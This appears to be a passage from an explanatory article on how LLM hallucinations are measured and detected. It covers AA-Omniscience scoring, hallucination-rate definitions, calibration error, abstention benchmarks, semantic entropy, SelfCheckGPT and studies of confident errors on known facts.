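| Hallucination rate | w / (w + a) |

The F-score is the harmonic mean of the first two measures. The net score uses an error penalty of 1. The AA-Omniscience index, the main score of Artificial Analysis's test, is the net score multiplied by 100. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined.

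The share of all questions a model answers wrongly is its hallucination rate multiplied by the share of questions it didn't get right. Model A, which has GPT-5.5's figures, has an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%, so it gives wrong answers to 0.86 × 43%, or about 37%, of all questions. Model B, which is invented, has an accuracy of 35% and a hallucination rate of 30%, so it gives wrong answers to 0.30 × 65%, or 19.5%, of all questions.

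| | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57.0% | 35.0% | A |
| Accuracy given an attempt | 60.7% | 64.2% | B |
| F-score | 58.8 | 45.3 | A |
| Net score (penalty 1) | 20.0 | 15.5 | A |
| Score with penalty 3 | −53.9 | −23.5 | B |
| Hallucination rate | 86% | 30% | B |

Per 100 questions, A gives 22 more right answers than B and 17.5 more wrong ones. The models therefore tie when the error penalty is 22/17.5, or about 1.26, and B leads when it is higher. Above a penalty of about 1.8, both scores are negative, so a model that declined every question would beat them.

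Accuracy given an attempt is easy to inflate, because a model that answers only the one question it is sure of scores 100%. The F-score prevents this but still rewards a lot of guessing. Answering one more question raises the F-score, on average, if the chance of being right is more than half the current score. Model A would therefore raise its score, on average, by guessing whenever its chance of being right is above 29%. This threshold can't exceed 50%, because the F-score can't exceed 100.

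The hallucination rate can also get worse when a model improves. Suppose model B learns the answers to all the questions it used to decline. Its accuracy rises from 35% to 80.5%, and it makes no new mistakes. Yet its hallucination rate rises from 30% to 100%, because it no longer declines any questions and all its remaining failures are wrong answers. The rate describes only what a model does when it lacks the right answer, so it means little without the model's accuracy.

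### One name for several rates

Researchers also use the term "hallucination rate" for other quantities. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, uses it for the share of all questions answered wrongly. The study tested 11 models on 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. When the models had to choose an option after reasoning step by step, they were wrong 13.1% of the time. Şenol then had each model list the information a question required, rate its confidence in each item, and abstain if the average rating was below 0.9. Wrong answers fell to 8.9% of all questions, or 10.3% of the questions the models answered. By Artificial Analysis's definition, the hallucination rate fell from 100%, when the models couldn't abstain, to about 42%.

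Journalists have confused these rates. Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark. It Also Hallucinates More Than Any Competitor* divides GPT-5.5's hallucination rate of 86% by its accuracy of 57% and concludes that the model gives 1.51 false answers for every correct one. But the 86% applies only to the 43% of questions that the model didn't get right, so it answered 37% of all questions falsely, or about 0.65 false answers for every correct one. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, treats a Google model's 4.2% hallucination rate as its error rate on all factual questions. The same article says that the model got at least 45% of the questions right, so it was wrong on at most 4.2% of the other 55%, or 2.3% of all questions.

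Developers' own figures can be hard to compare with independent ones. In its September 2026 launch post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI first reported a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then changed it to 2% within about three hours, according to archived copies cited in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for the same model, presumably because it used different questions, a different definition of hallucination, or both.

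### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis introduced its test in November 2025. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the humanities and science. A question-writing system based on GPT-5 drew the facts from authoritative sources, then revised or removed unclear questions. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. To make sure the questions were hard, the developers also tried them on models from many companies.

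The models have no search tools. The prompt instructs them to give only the answer and states that admitting ignorance is better than answering incorrectly. It doesn't specify how much better, so a model can't infer that answering raises its expected score only when its chance of being right is above 50%. A language model then grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. Partly correct responses score zero, as abstentions do.

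Only three of the 36 models tested scored above zero. The table shows four of the 36, with calculated figures marked "≈".

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | ≈ 49% | ≈ 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | ≈ 39% | ≈ 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | ≈ 22% | ≈ −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | ≈ 49% | ≈ −10 |

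Grok 4 and GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) tied for the highest accuracy, but GPT-5 gave about ten more wrong answers per 100 questions. GPT-5 ranked below Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model that got less than half as many questions right.

A model that declined every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that a later version could use a penalty of 0.5. GPT-5 would then score about 14 and Haiku about 5, so their order also depends on the penalty. Which models score above zero depends on the questions too. The test's developers chose hard ones, and adding easy ones would lift many of the 33 other models above zero with no change to the models themselves.

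A net score is less precise than an accuracy score from the same number of questions, because a single answer can move it by two points instead of one. Its standard error is

√((c + w − (c − w)²) / n)

For Claude 4.1 Opus this is about 1.1 index points, compared with 0.6 points for its accuracy. Its score of 4.8 is therefore reliably above zero, but Grok 4's score is so close to zero that its sign could be due to the choice of questions.

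Jackson and colleagues point out that the phrasing of the questions might also suit OpenAI's models, since GPT-5 wrote them. The overall ranking doesn't show differences between fields. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science.

### Results for newer models

By September 2026, scores on the original test had risen a lot, and each measure had a different leader. According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra had the highest index, at 44, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%. MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters judging by its name, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. Even a model that knows very little can achieve such a rate by declining to answer almost every question it doesn't know the answer to.

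Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 got 67.2% of questions right, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, but that its hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%. That is 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones per 100 questions, so the index stayed the same. With any penalty above 1 for a wrong answer, Fable 5 would be ahead. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy, which is an improvement under any penalty.

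In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 1.1 of the test, which has 3,000 questions. It removed questions that had become too easy or had been public, and corrected faulty ones. Most models score lower on the new version, so its results can't be compared with the old ones.

Claude Fable 5.2 leads the new version with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, so it is wrong on about 12% of all questions and its hallucination rate is about 57%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has the second-highest accuracy of any model. Its accuracy is at most 77%, because Fable 5.2 takes the top three places at different effort settings, with 79%, 78% and 77%.

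Two versions of Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at about 4%. Carbon, the model Voss wrote about, answers at least 45% of questions correctly and at most 2.3% incorrectly. Even at 45% accuracy, it would overtake Fable 5.2 at an error penalty of about 3.5. Fable 5.2 is the better choice for someone who wants as many right answers as possible and can check them, but Carbon may be better for someone who would act on an answer without checking it.

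Fable 5.2's score may include answers from another model. The label "default fallback" in its results means that questions flagged by safety filters can be passed to a different model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 in June, this happened in about 8% of tasks across all its tests, mostly on scientific questions.

Artificial Analysis also uses the test in its overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index. According to Artificial Analysis, accuracy counts for 10% of the index and the non-hallucination rate (100% minus the hallucination rate) for 5%. The net score isn't used. Model B would get more points from these two parts (3.5 + 3.5 = 7) than model A (5.7 + 0.7 = 6.4), although A has the higher net score.

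This formula can also lower a model's score when the model knows more. Fable 5.2 earns about 7.9 + 2.1 = 10 points. If it correctly answered the 9% of questions that it now declines or gets only partly right, and still made the same mistakes, its accuracy would rise to 88% and its hallucination rate to 100%, so its score would fall to 8.8 points. Its net score would instead rise from 67 to 76.

### Claims about fewer hallucinations

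*Jais 3* (2026) describes six models for Arabic speakers, with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, from a team led by an Abu Dhabi university. It reports "far fewer hallucinations" than open models of comparable size. A model can hallucinate less by answering more questions correctly, by declining more of them, or both. Readers need the shares of right, wrong and declined answers to tell which.

The Jais team also translated SimpleQA Verified into Arabic and checked 15 existing sets of Arabic test questions. Three language models reviewed every item, and the team removed the 5.3% that all three flagged as flawed. One question listed 15 as the correct number of NATO members, although there are now 32. Faulty questions like this distort scores more when errors are penalized. A model that correctly answers 32 loses one point on an accuracy test, but two points when the penalty is 1, because it gets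 −1 instead of +1. The test would also record its correct answer as a hallucination.

### Calibration error

Instead of letting a model abstain, a tester can ask how confident it is. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, asks for a confidence between 0% and 100% with each answer and reports a calibration error. To calculate it, the tester groups answers with similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its share of right answers:

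calibration error = √(Σ share of answers in group × (confidence − accuracy)²)

Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 30% are right, and 40 answers at 50% confidence, of which 20% are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 60 and 30 percentage points, so the calibration error is √(0.6 × 0.6² + 0.4 × 0.3²), or about 50%.

A high calibration error shows that a model's stated confidence is unreliable, but not how often the model hallucinates. The preprint of the *Nature* paper gives two extreme examples. A model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero. A model that is always right but always states 0% confidence never hallucinates, yet its calibration error is 100%.

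The calibration error also depends on how hard the test is. If a model always states 90% confidence, its error is 80 percentage points on a test where it gets 10% right and zero on a test where it gets 90% right. Calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam can therefore fall because newer models get more questions right, even if their stated confidence is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

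Artificial Analysis includes a revised version of this exam in its index and keeps the official prompt, which asks for a confidence score. But its published scores depend only on whether the answers are right, so expressing doubt does not improve a model's score.

In Şenol's experiment, stated confidence only roughly separated the answers that were likely to be right from the rest. Raising the confidence threshold for answering from 0.5 to 0.8 only reduced the share of questions answered from 94.5% to 93.7%, so most ratings were evidently above 0.8. Raising it to 0.9 removed another 6.1% of questions, and the models had been right on about three-quarters of those. Ratings between 0.8 and 0.9 were therefore somewhat too high on average, though they described the information behind an answer and not the answer itself.

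### Questions that have no answer

All the tests above use questions that someone can answer. As Kalai and colleagues point out, people also ask questions that nobody can answer, such as when a person was born if the date was never published. A better memory doesn't help with these, and the only good response is to explain what is wrong or missing.

AbstentionBench, released by researchers at Meta in 2025, combines 20 sets of such questions with ordinary ones. Some have no known answer, while others leave out necessary information, rest on a false premise, ask for an opinion or depend on facts that have changed. The researchers tested 20 models and found that larger ones were hardly better at abstaining. Additional training in reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the main subjects of such training. A carefully written prompt helped but didn't solve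 the problem. Later models may behave differently.

A test like this needs answerable questions too, because otherwise a model that always declines would get a perfect score. It also measures a different skill from the one AA-Omniscience measures, so a model could do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. A model has to understand a mathematics problem to notice that it lacks a necessary number, but to decline a question about an obscure court case, it has to recognize that it doesn't know the answer, which it can't learn from the question itself.

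### Hedges, costly errors and needless abstentions

One example in AA-Omniscience's grading instructions asks who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy. The sample response says that the model doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The grader must mark this as not attempted, even though the reference answer is Carl Ginet. Like a similar rule in SimpleQA Verified, this stops a model from earning points by listing guesses. But a response with two wrong names would presumably get the same mark, and a user might find that response misleading and the one that includes Ginet useful.

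The grader also treats trivial and serious errors alike. In another example, the question is which version of NumPy, a software library, first included a feature. The answer "1.5" counts as wrong because the reference is "1.5.0", and it is penalized as heavily as naming the wrong county in a court case. The grading instructions are also inconsistent about numbers. Under them, "100.2 million" counts as correct when the reference is 100 million, but "28.1 million" counts as only partly correct when the reference is 28 million.

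No single penalty for wrong answers can reflect how much harm each error would do. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's guidance for its models ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. This ranking doesn't specify how many unanswered questions are worth accepting to avoid one error. Publishing the shares of right, wrong and declined answers for each field would let users apply their own penalty.

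Finally, these scores don't show whether an abstention was necessary. In Şenol's experiment, the models declined 12.3% of the questions at the 0.9 threshold. The paper classes 69% of these abstentions as "lost value", apparently meaning questions that the same model got right when it had to answer. Accuracy over all questions fell from 86.9% to 78.7%, which fits this reading. The net score also fell, from 73.8 to 69.8, so abstaining in this way is worthwhile only if an error loses about twice as many points as a right answer earns.

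GPT-5-mini's abstentions on SimpleQA were much better justified, because it got only about 9% of the declined questions right when it had to guess. Guessing is also harder on SimpleQA, which isn't multiple choice. A net score gives zero for an abstention whether or not it was justified. To find out, the tester has to ask the declined questions again and require an answer, preferably wording each question several ways so that a lucky guess isn't mistaken for a fact the model could recall.

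## Does disagreement between repeated answers reveal a falsehood?

Every score described so far requires a reference answer. Someone asking a chatbot a question usually doesn't have one, but they can ask again. A model tends to repeat its answer when it has learned the fact, but often changes it otherwise, because no single answer is much more probable than the others. The two-answer check that Kalai and colleagues tried on SimpleQA relies on this tendency. Other researchers sample more answers and calculate how much the answers disagree.

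### Semantic entropy

Comparing only the text of the answers would exaggerate the disagreement, because a model can word the same answer in many ways. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, therefore group answers by meaning. In their example, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if these count as three answers, but only 0.33 if the first two count as one.

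Their method has three steps. The tester samples several answers to the same question. A smaller language model then compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. Finally, the tester calculates the entropy of the groups. The original version uses the model's probabilities, but a simpler one only counts answers:

semantic entropy = −Σ (share of answers in group) × ln(share of answers in group)

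The result is in nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Here are some possible results from asking a model ten times which network first aired *Homeland* (the right answer is Showtime):

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 10 Showtime | 0 |
| 10 HBO | 0 |
| 5 Showtime, 5 HBO | 0.69 |
| 7 Showtime, 2 HBO, 1 FX | 0.80 |
| 10 different networks | 2.30 |

For the split of 7, 2 and 1, the three groups contribute 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23 to the entropy. Ten identical answers have zero entropy whether they are true or false, so the method can't detect an error that the model repeats every time. Entropy also differs somewhat from doubt about the leading answer, since the 5–5 split has lower entropy than the 7–2–1 split even though only the second has a clear favorite.

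### Testing a detector

Researchers usually judge such detectors by their AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the same measure as the AUC of Aijaz and colleagues' probes. Here, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting as half (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*). A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and one that assigns scores at random has an AUROC of 0.5.

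Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT-30B, a model from 2022, on trivia questions. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83, and counting the groups did nearly as well, at 0.79. With ten samples per question, the model gave an average of 3.9 different answers to questions it got wrong and 1.9 to those it got right.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of the method, appeared in *Nature* a year later. The study tested six open models on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, Google searches and simple mathematics. Each model answered each question ten times to calculate the entropy, and once more with little randomness for GPT-4 to grade against the reference answer. The table shows the average AUROC over the 30 combinations of model and question set.

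| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy without grouping by meaning | 0.691 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.687 |

The version that only counts answers did about as well as the one that uses probabilities, so the method also works with chatbots that return only text.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.79 can still make many mistakes. It might, for example, flag 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. If a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, the detector would flag 120 wrong answers and 160 right ones, so more than half of its warnings would be false alarms. It would also miss 80 wrong answers.

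Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect only confabulations, their term for errors that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. For example, a model asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D. They infer from their results that such errors were a main cause of wrong answers. That inference is reasonable for the models they tested, which date from 2023.

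### Longer answers

A biography contains many claims, and two versions can differ just because they mention different things. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) therefore checks one sentence at a time. It generates 20 more passages from the same prompt and asks a language model whether each passage supports the sentence. The score is roughly the share of passages that don't support it.

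This score describes the statement the user received, while semantic entropy describes the question. Suppose a chatbot answers "Showtime", and ten further answers split 7, 2 and 1 as above. Three of the ten don't support the answer, so its score is 0.3. If the chatbot had answered "FX", the score would be 0.9. The semantic entropy of the ten answers is 0.80 in both cases.

Manakul and colleagues tested their method, SelfCheckGPT, on 238 passages that GPT-3 wrote in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people. Annotators found something false in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. Each method's score was roughly the share of flagged sentences that were false, averaged over all cut-offs, so random flagging would score 73%. SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4%, against 87.5% for the best method based on GPT-3's token probabilities.

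A harder test was to find wholly invented sentences in passages that were not entirely invented. SelfCheckGPT scored 53.2%, and random flagging scored 29.7%. Comparing the sentences with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, instead of the 20 samples, raised the score to 65.3%. Agreement between samples was therefore a useful substitute for a reference text, but it clearly worked less well.

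Farquhar and colleagues adapted semantic entropy to biographies of 21 people written by GPT-4. A language model split each biography into claims and, for each claim, wrote six questions that the claim might answer. GPT-4 then answered every question three more times, and the claim's score was the average entropy across its questions. Of the 150 claims, 45 were false, and the method detected them better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true did. It needed about 130 extra answers per biography, not counting the calls needed to write the questions.

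### When do two answers mean the same thing?

Decisions about which answers match are sometimes wrong. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of these decisions by hand on each of two question sets and found that 92.7% and 95.5% were right. In one error from the *Nature* study, the model was asked about the launch of BSkyB's digital service and answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in two others. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the method put them in different groups and wrongly flagged the answer.

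For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule, under which two answers match if one implies the other and neither contradicts the other. This would fix the BSkyB error, but the entropy would then depend on the order of the answers. Suppose the samples are "1998", "1 October 1998" and "2 March 1998". The software compares each new answer with the first member of each group. If "1998" comes first, both dates match it, and the entropy is zero. If the two dates come first, they form separate groups, and the entropy is 0.64.

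Li and Du (2026) criticize strict grouping for this reason in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*. They let an answer belong partly to several groups and report more stable estimates, especially with few samples.

Even when answers are grouped perfectly by meaning, they can disagree and all be correct, because some questions have several right answers. One question in AmbigQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions, is how many jurors sit in a criminal trial. The accepted answers are 6, 7, 12 and 15 because the number depends on the jurisdiction. A model that gives all four when asked repeatedly has high semantic entropy, even though none is false.

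### Weaker results on newer models

Researchers at the bank BNY tested 13 detectors on newer models. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, found that the standard version of semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.62 on GPT-5.4, depending on the question set. Most of the seven sets supply a document or an image, but two test recall: AmbigQA, and finance and law questions from AA-Omniscience. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4:

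| Detector | Finance and law | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.507 | 0.623 |
| Degrees of similarity instead of groups | 0.538 | 0.629 |
| Variation in token probabilities between samples | 0.721 | 0.630 |
| Token probability combined with similarity | 0.580 | 0.670 |
| Classifier trained on labeled examples | 0.713 | 0.611 |

Each question set has only about 200 questions, and the best detector's confidence interval always overlapped with at least one other detector's. Across all models and question sets, trained classifiers came first or tied for first in 14 of 26 comparisons, but they need examples already marked right or wrong.

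Semantic entropy did badly because the answers to a question often fell into a single group. This happened for 39% of the questions with hallucinated answers on AmbigQA and 99% on a set of invented financial summaries. An error with zero entropy can at best tie with a right answer, so the AUROC can't exceed 1 − 0.99/2, or 0.505, when 99% of errors are like this, or about 0.8 when 39% are.

However, a single group doesn't always mean that the answers agreed. Pawar and colleagues converted each answer into a list of numbers and grouped answers whose numbers were similar, without checking whether the answers implied each other. "December 15, 2021" and "December 15, 2022" probably look almost identical by this method, though at most one can be right. On the financial summaries, using degrees of similarity instead of groups raised the AUROC on GPT-5.4 from 0.49 to 0.75 with the same samples, so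 the samples must have differed in ways that the grouping missed. The fall from 0.79 in the *Nature* study is therefore partly due to the method, and the question sets also differ.

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, did check whether answers implied each other, and semantic entropy still had an AUROC of only about 0.51 on 200 TruthfulQA questions. But TruthfulQA is an unusually hard test for any method based on disagreement, because it asks about common misconceptions, which a model may have learned from its training text and repeat every time.

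### Temperature and training

How much a model's answers vary depends partly on the sampling temperature. Raising it makes improbable tokens more likely. Suppose a model gives three one-token answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 they become 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and at temperature 2 they become 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. The entropy is 0.35 at temperature 0.5, 0.80 at temperature 1 and 1.02 at temperature 2, although the model's parameters are the same. An entropy cut-off chosen at one temperature is therefore wrong for another.

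No temperature seems to be best for every test. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at 0.5, while Farquhar and colleagues used 1 and found that the details of sampling mattered little. As the temperature increased from 0.5 to 1.2, the average AUROC of the classifiers trained by Pawar and colleagues fell from 0.70 to 0.46 on AmbigQA but rose from 0.63 to 0.71 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

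Training for chat can also narrow a model's range of answers. Liu drew ten answers to each of 200 TruthfulQA questions from the pretrained and chat versions of Qwen3-14B. All ten answers fell into one group on 1.0% of the questions for the pretrained version and 28.5% for the chat version. This share varied greatly between model families and was 5.5% for a chat version of Llama and 1.0% for one of Mistral. In a test of 50 questions with five answers each, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.5 only lowered the share from 62% to 38%.

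These figures probably overstate how much chat training narrowed the range of meanings in the model's answers. For this comparison, Liu grouped answers by the pairs of letters they share. Chat training makes a model's phrasing more uniform, which would put more answers in the same group even if their meanings varied as much as before. The models were also small, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on a leading model, whose pretrained version is rarely public.

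Developers could try to restore this variety through training. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) rewards varied phrasings of an answer over near-identical ones. Semantic entropy ignores wording, so to change it, the training would also have to make the model's wrong answers differ in meaning.

### Cheaper checks

Generating ten samples takes about ten times as much computation as generating one answer, and comparing them adds to that. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) reports that methods using several samples detect more hallucinations but need more computation than methods using one. A tester can reduce the computation by drawing fewer samples. SelfCheckGPT's scores for whole passages had a correlation of 0.78 with human ratings when it used 20 samples and 0.76 when it used four.

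The comparisons can also take less computation. Manakul and colleagues tried flagging a sentence if it contained a word that rarely appeared in the other samples. This scored 85.6% on the main test, better than several more complicated versions. *SelfCheck-Eval* refines the method by counting words with very similar meanings together. Researchers can also train a probe to predict semantic entropy from a model's activations. Once trained, the probe needs access to the activations but no extra samples.

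### Rewording or resampling?

Semantic entropy is calculated from repeated answers to one wording of a question, so it can miss an error that depends on the wording. Suppose a model answers "boatman" ten times out of ten when asked for the occupation of the Swan of Avon, but "playwright" when the question names Shakespeare. Resampling the first question gives an entropy of zero, and the disagreement appears only when the question is reworded.

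Rewording can also miss errors that resampling would find. Suppose a model gives "HBO" a probability of 0.3 under every wording of the *Homeland* question, and no other network more than 0.05. With greedy decoding, ten wordings would all produce "HBO", but ten samples of a single wording would include about seven answers other than "HBO".

A tester limited to ten responses could therefore sample one response to each of ten wordings, which would pick up variation both from rewording the question and from repeating it. *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks* (2025) combines the two in a similar way. A language model rewrites the question, and the software discards versions too close to the original or too far from it. This does not separate the two effects, and *Compared to What?* (2026) suggests that an effect of changing the prompt should exceed the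 variation from repeating it.

Rewriting a question can also hide a real ambiguity. A paraphrase of the question about jurors might specify an American trial, and the answers would then agree. In *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026), the AUROC for spotting ambiguous questions was 0.708 with mechanical changes that ignored the meaning, but 0.637 when a language model paraphrased the questions.

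There is little direct evidence on how many errors each method finds that the other misses. The closest study, *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026), retested questions that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B had got wrong, using other wordings, instructions and sampling settings. With ten wordings, the model answered correctly at least once for 62% of the errors, never answered correctly but expressed doubt at least once for 2%, and did neither for 36%.

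The 62% may overstate the share of errors that only rewording can expose, because resampling the original question might have produced some of the same right answers. Some of the right answers may also have been lucky guesses. For the typical question in this group, Gemma answered only 17% of the 30 wordings correctly, and Llama only 13%.

Kim and colleagues also ran seven existing uncertainty-based detectors on the original wording alone. On average, the detectors missed 36% of the errors that another attempt could correct and 34% of those that none could. The rates may be similar because a model that never finds the right answer can still give a different wrong one each time. (Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" only for errors that no attempt corrects, whereas the *Nature* study uses it for errors that vary.) The detectors were best at flagging responses that already expressed doubt,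 missing only 23% of them. Counting such responses as hallucinations therefore makes a detector look more useful than it is, since the reader has already been warned.

When one of the instructions allowed the model to say "I don't know", the share of errors that the model never corrected or doubted in any attempt fell from 36% to 4%. The detectors missed half of these errors.

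## What can catch a falsehood that a model repeats with certainty?

A check that looks for disagreement among a model's answers cannot catch a false answer that the model gives every time. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues sort errors by whether the model has stored the right fact and whether it is certain of its wrong answer. The first distinction affects the remedy, because a better prompt can bring out a fact only if the model has stored it.

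### Errors on known facts

Simhi and colleagues tested Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Each model answered each question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling. The researchers counted a fact as known if all six answers matched the reference and unknown if none did. On TriviaQA, about 66% of the facts were known and 30% unknown, compared with 32% and 63% on Natural Questions. The researchers set aside the few remaining facts.

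They then asked about the known facts again, with different text before the question. Some prompts included instructions to be accurate, and others imitated a hesitant user. One described two students, Alice and Bob, who need only half marks to pass a hard test. The models now got 4–6% of the known facts wrong on TriviaQA and 7–14% on Natural Questions. Llama, for example, had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt included an instruction to be truthful and accurate.

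The new text may not explain all of these errors, because the models also had fewer examples to imitate in the second test. It put only one solved question before the real one, while the first test put three.

The researchers checked whether they had sorted the facts correctly by steering the model, or changing its activations while it answers. They averaged the activations behind right answers, subtracted the average behind wrong answers, and added a multiple of the difference at 48 places in the network. Steering adds no facts, so it should help only if the model already has the right fact. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13–21% of the errors on known facts (the paper's text gives the maximum as 22%) and 5–7% of the errors on unknown facts.

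The difference supports the sorting, but part of it may have a simpler explanation. The known facts were selected because the model gets them right under a slightly different prompt, so almost any disturbance might push some answers back to the right one. Steering in a random direction would test this. "Unknown" also means only that six attempts failed. Gekhman and colleagues found signs that a model knew some facts it never stated in 1,000 attempts, which might explain why steering corrected some of the unknown facts.

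### How common are certain errors?

Simhi and colleagues measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by the gap between that probability and that of the next most likely token, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones in a sample with equal numbers of both. Depending on the model, the questions and the measure, 9–43% of the errors on known facts counted as certain.

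The 9–43% range is a share of the errors models made on facts they knew, not of all answers. On Natural Questions, Mistral-7B knew 31% of the facts, got about 9% of those wrong under realistic prompts, and was certain in about 40% of those cases, judging by the first token. Multiplying the three gives 1.1% of all questions. Measuring certainty by semantic entropy instead gives 0.6%. The range also leaves out the model's certainty on the 64% of questions where it failed all six attempts. It doesn't show how often ordinary users encounter such errors either, because the researchers chose prompts that would induce them, which they name as a main limitation.

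The threshold for calling an answer "certain" can also be low. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from largely the same group, used a cut-off of about 0.5 for the probability of Mistral-7B's first token. An answer just above that cut-off counts as certain even though the model would start differently almost half the time. About 20% of the chat version's errors on known facts had a probability of 0.9 or more, which is more worrying.

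Strict grading can inflate the number of errors that a model appears to make with certainty, because it can mark a correct answer wrong for unexpected wording. In *HACK*, the researchers checked 40 apparent errors by hand and found that one was a correct answer. For the earlier paper, they used deliberately harsh filters for synonyms and similar wording, which removed 10–45% of the apparent errors.

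Many certain errors persist when the prompt changes. Simhi and colleagues compared pairs of realistic prompts on Natural Questions, using first-token probability to measure certainty. Of the questions with certain errors under at least one prompt, 26–41% had them under both, depending on the model. The overlap for randomly chosen errors was 5–14%. A user who rewords a question will therefore sometimes get another confident error.

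The researchers also tested existing methods of preventing errors on these cases. Prompting a model to check itself did worst, followed by methods that abstain when certainty is low, and probes did best. The certainty-based methods did poorly partly because the test consists of errors selected for their certainty. Probes improved by another 1–5% when high-certainty errors made up 65% of the training examples, but they still missed many.

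### What a certainty filter leaves behind

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 200 are false. On 60 of those questions, it repeats the same false answer every time. A filter that withholds uncertain answers removes the other 140 false ones, along with 80 true ones:

| | True answers | False answers | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| Filter | 720 | 60 | 7.7% |
| Stricter filter | 500 | 60 | 10.7% |

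The filter is worth using if the error penalty is above 80/140, or about 0.57. But making it stricter can raise the share of false answers, because the 60 stable errors have the highest possible certainty and a stricter filter removes only true answers.

Such filters may become less useful as models improve. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent if the greedy answer and 15 samples all have the same wrong meaning. Among nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. If the model in our example improved until only 100 of its answers were false, including the same 60 stable ones, the filter would catch 40% of the false answers instead of 70%.

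Tan and colleagues then tested detectors separately on the two kinds of error. This table gives the average AUROC over four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two question sets, calculated from their results:

| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Answer probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.89 | 0.75 |
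| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| The same probe combined with a second model's | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Semantic entropy scores below chance because the researchers selected self-consistent errors, for which all the samples agree, while the samples for a right answer sometimes differ. The drop for probes is more informative, because the selection didn't use activations.

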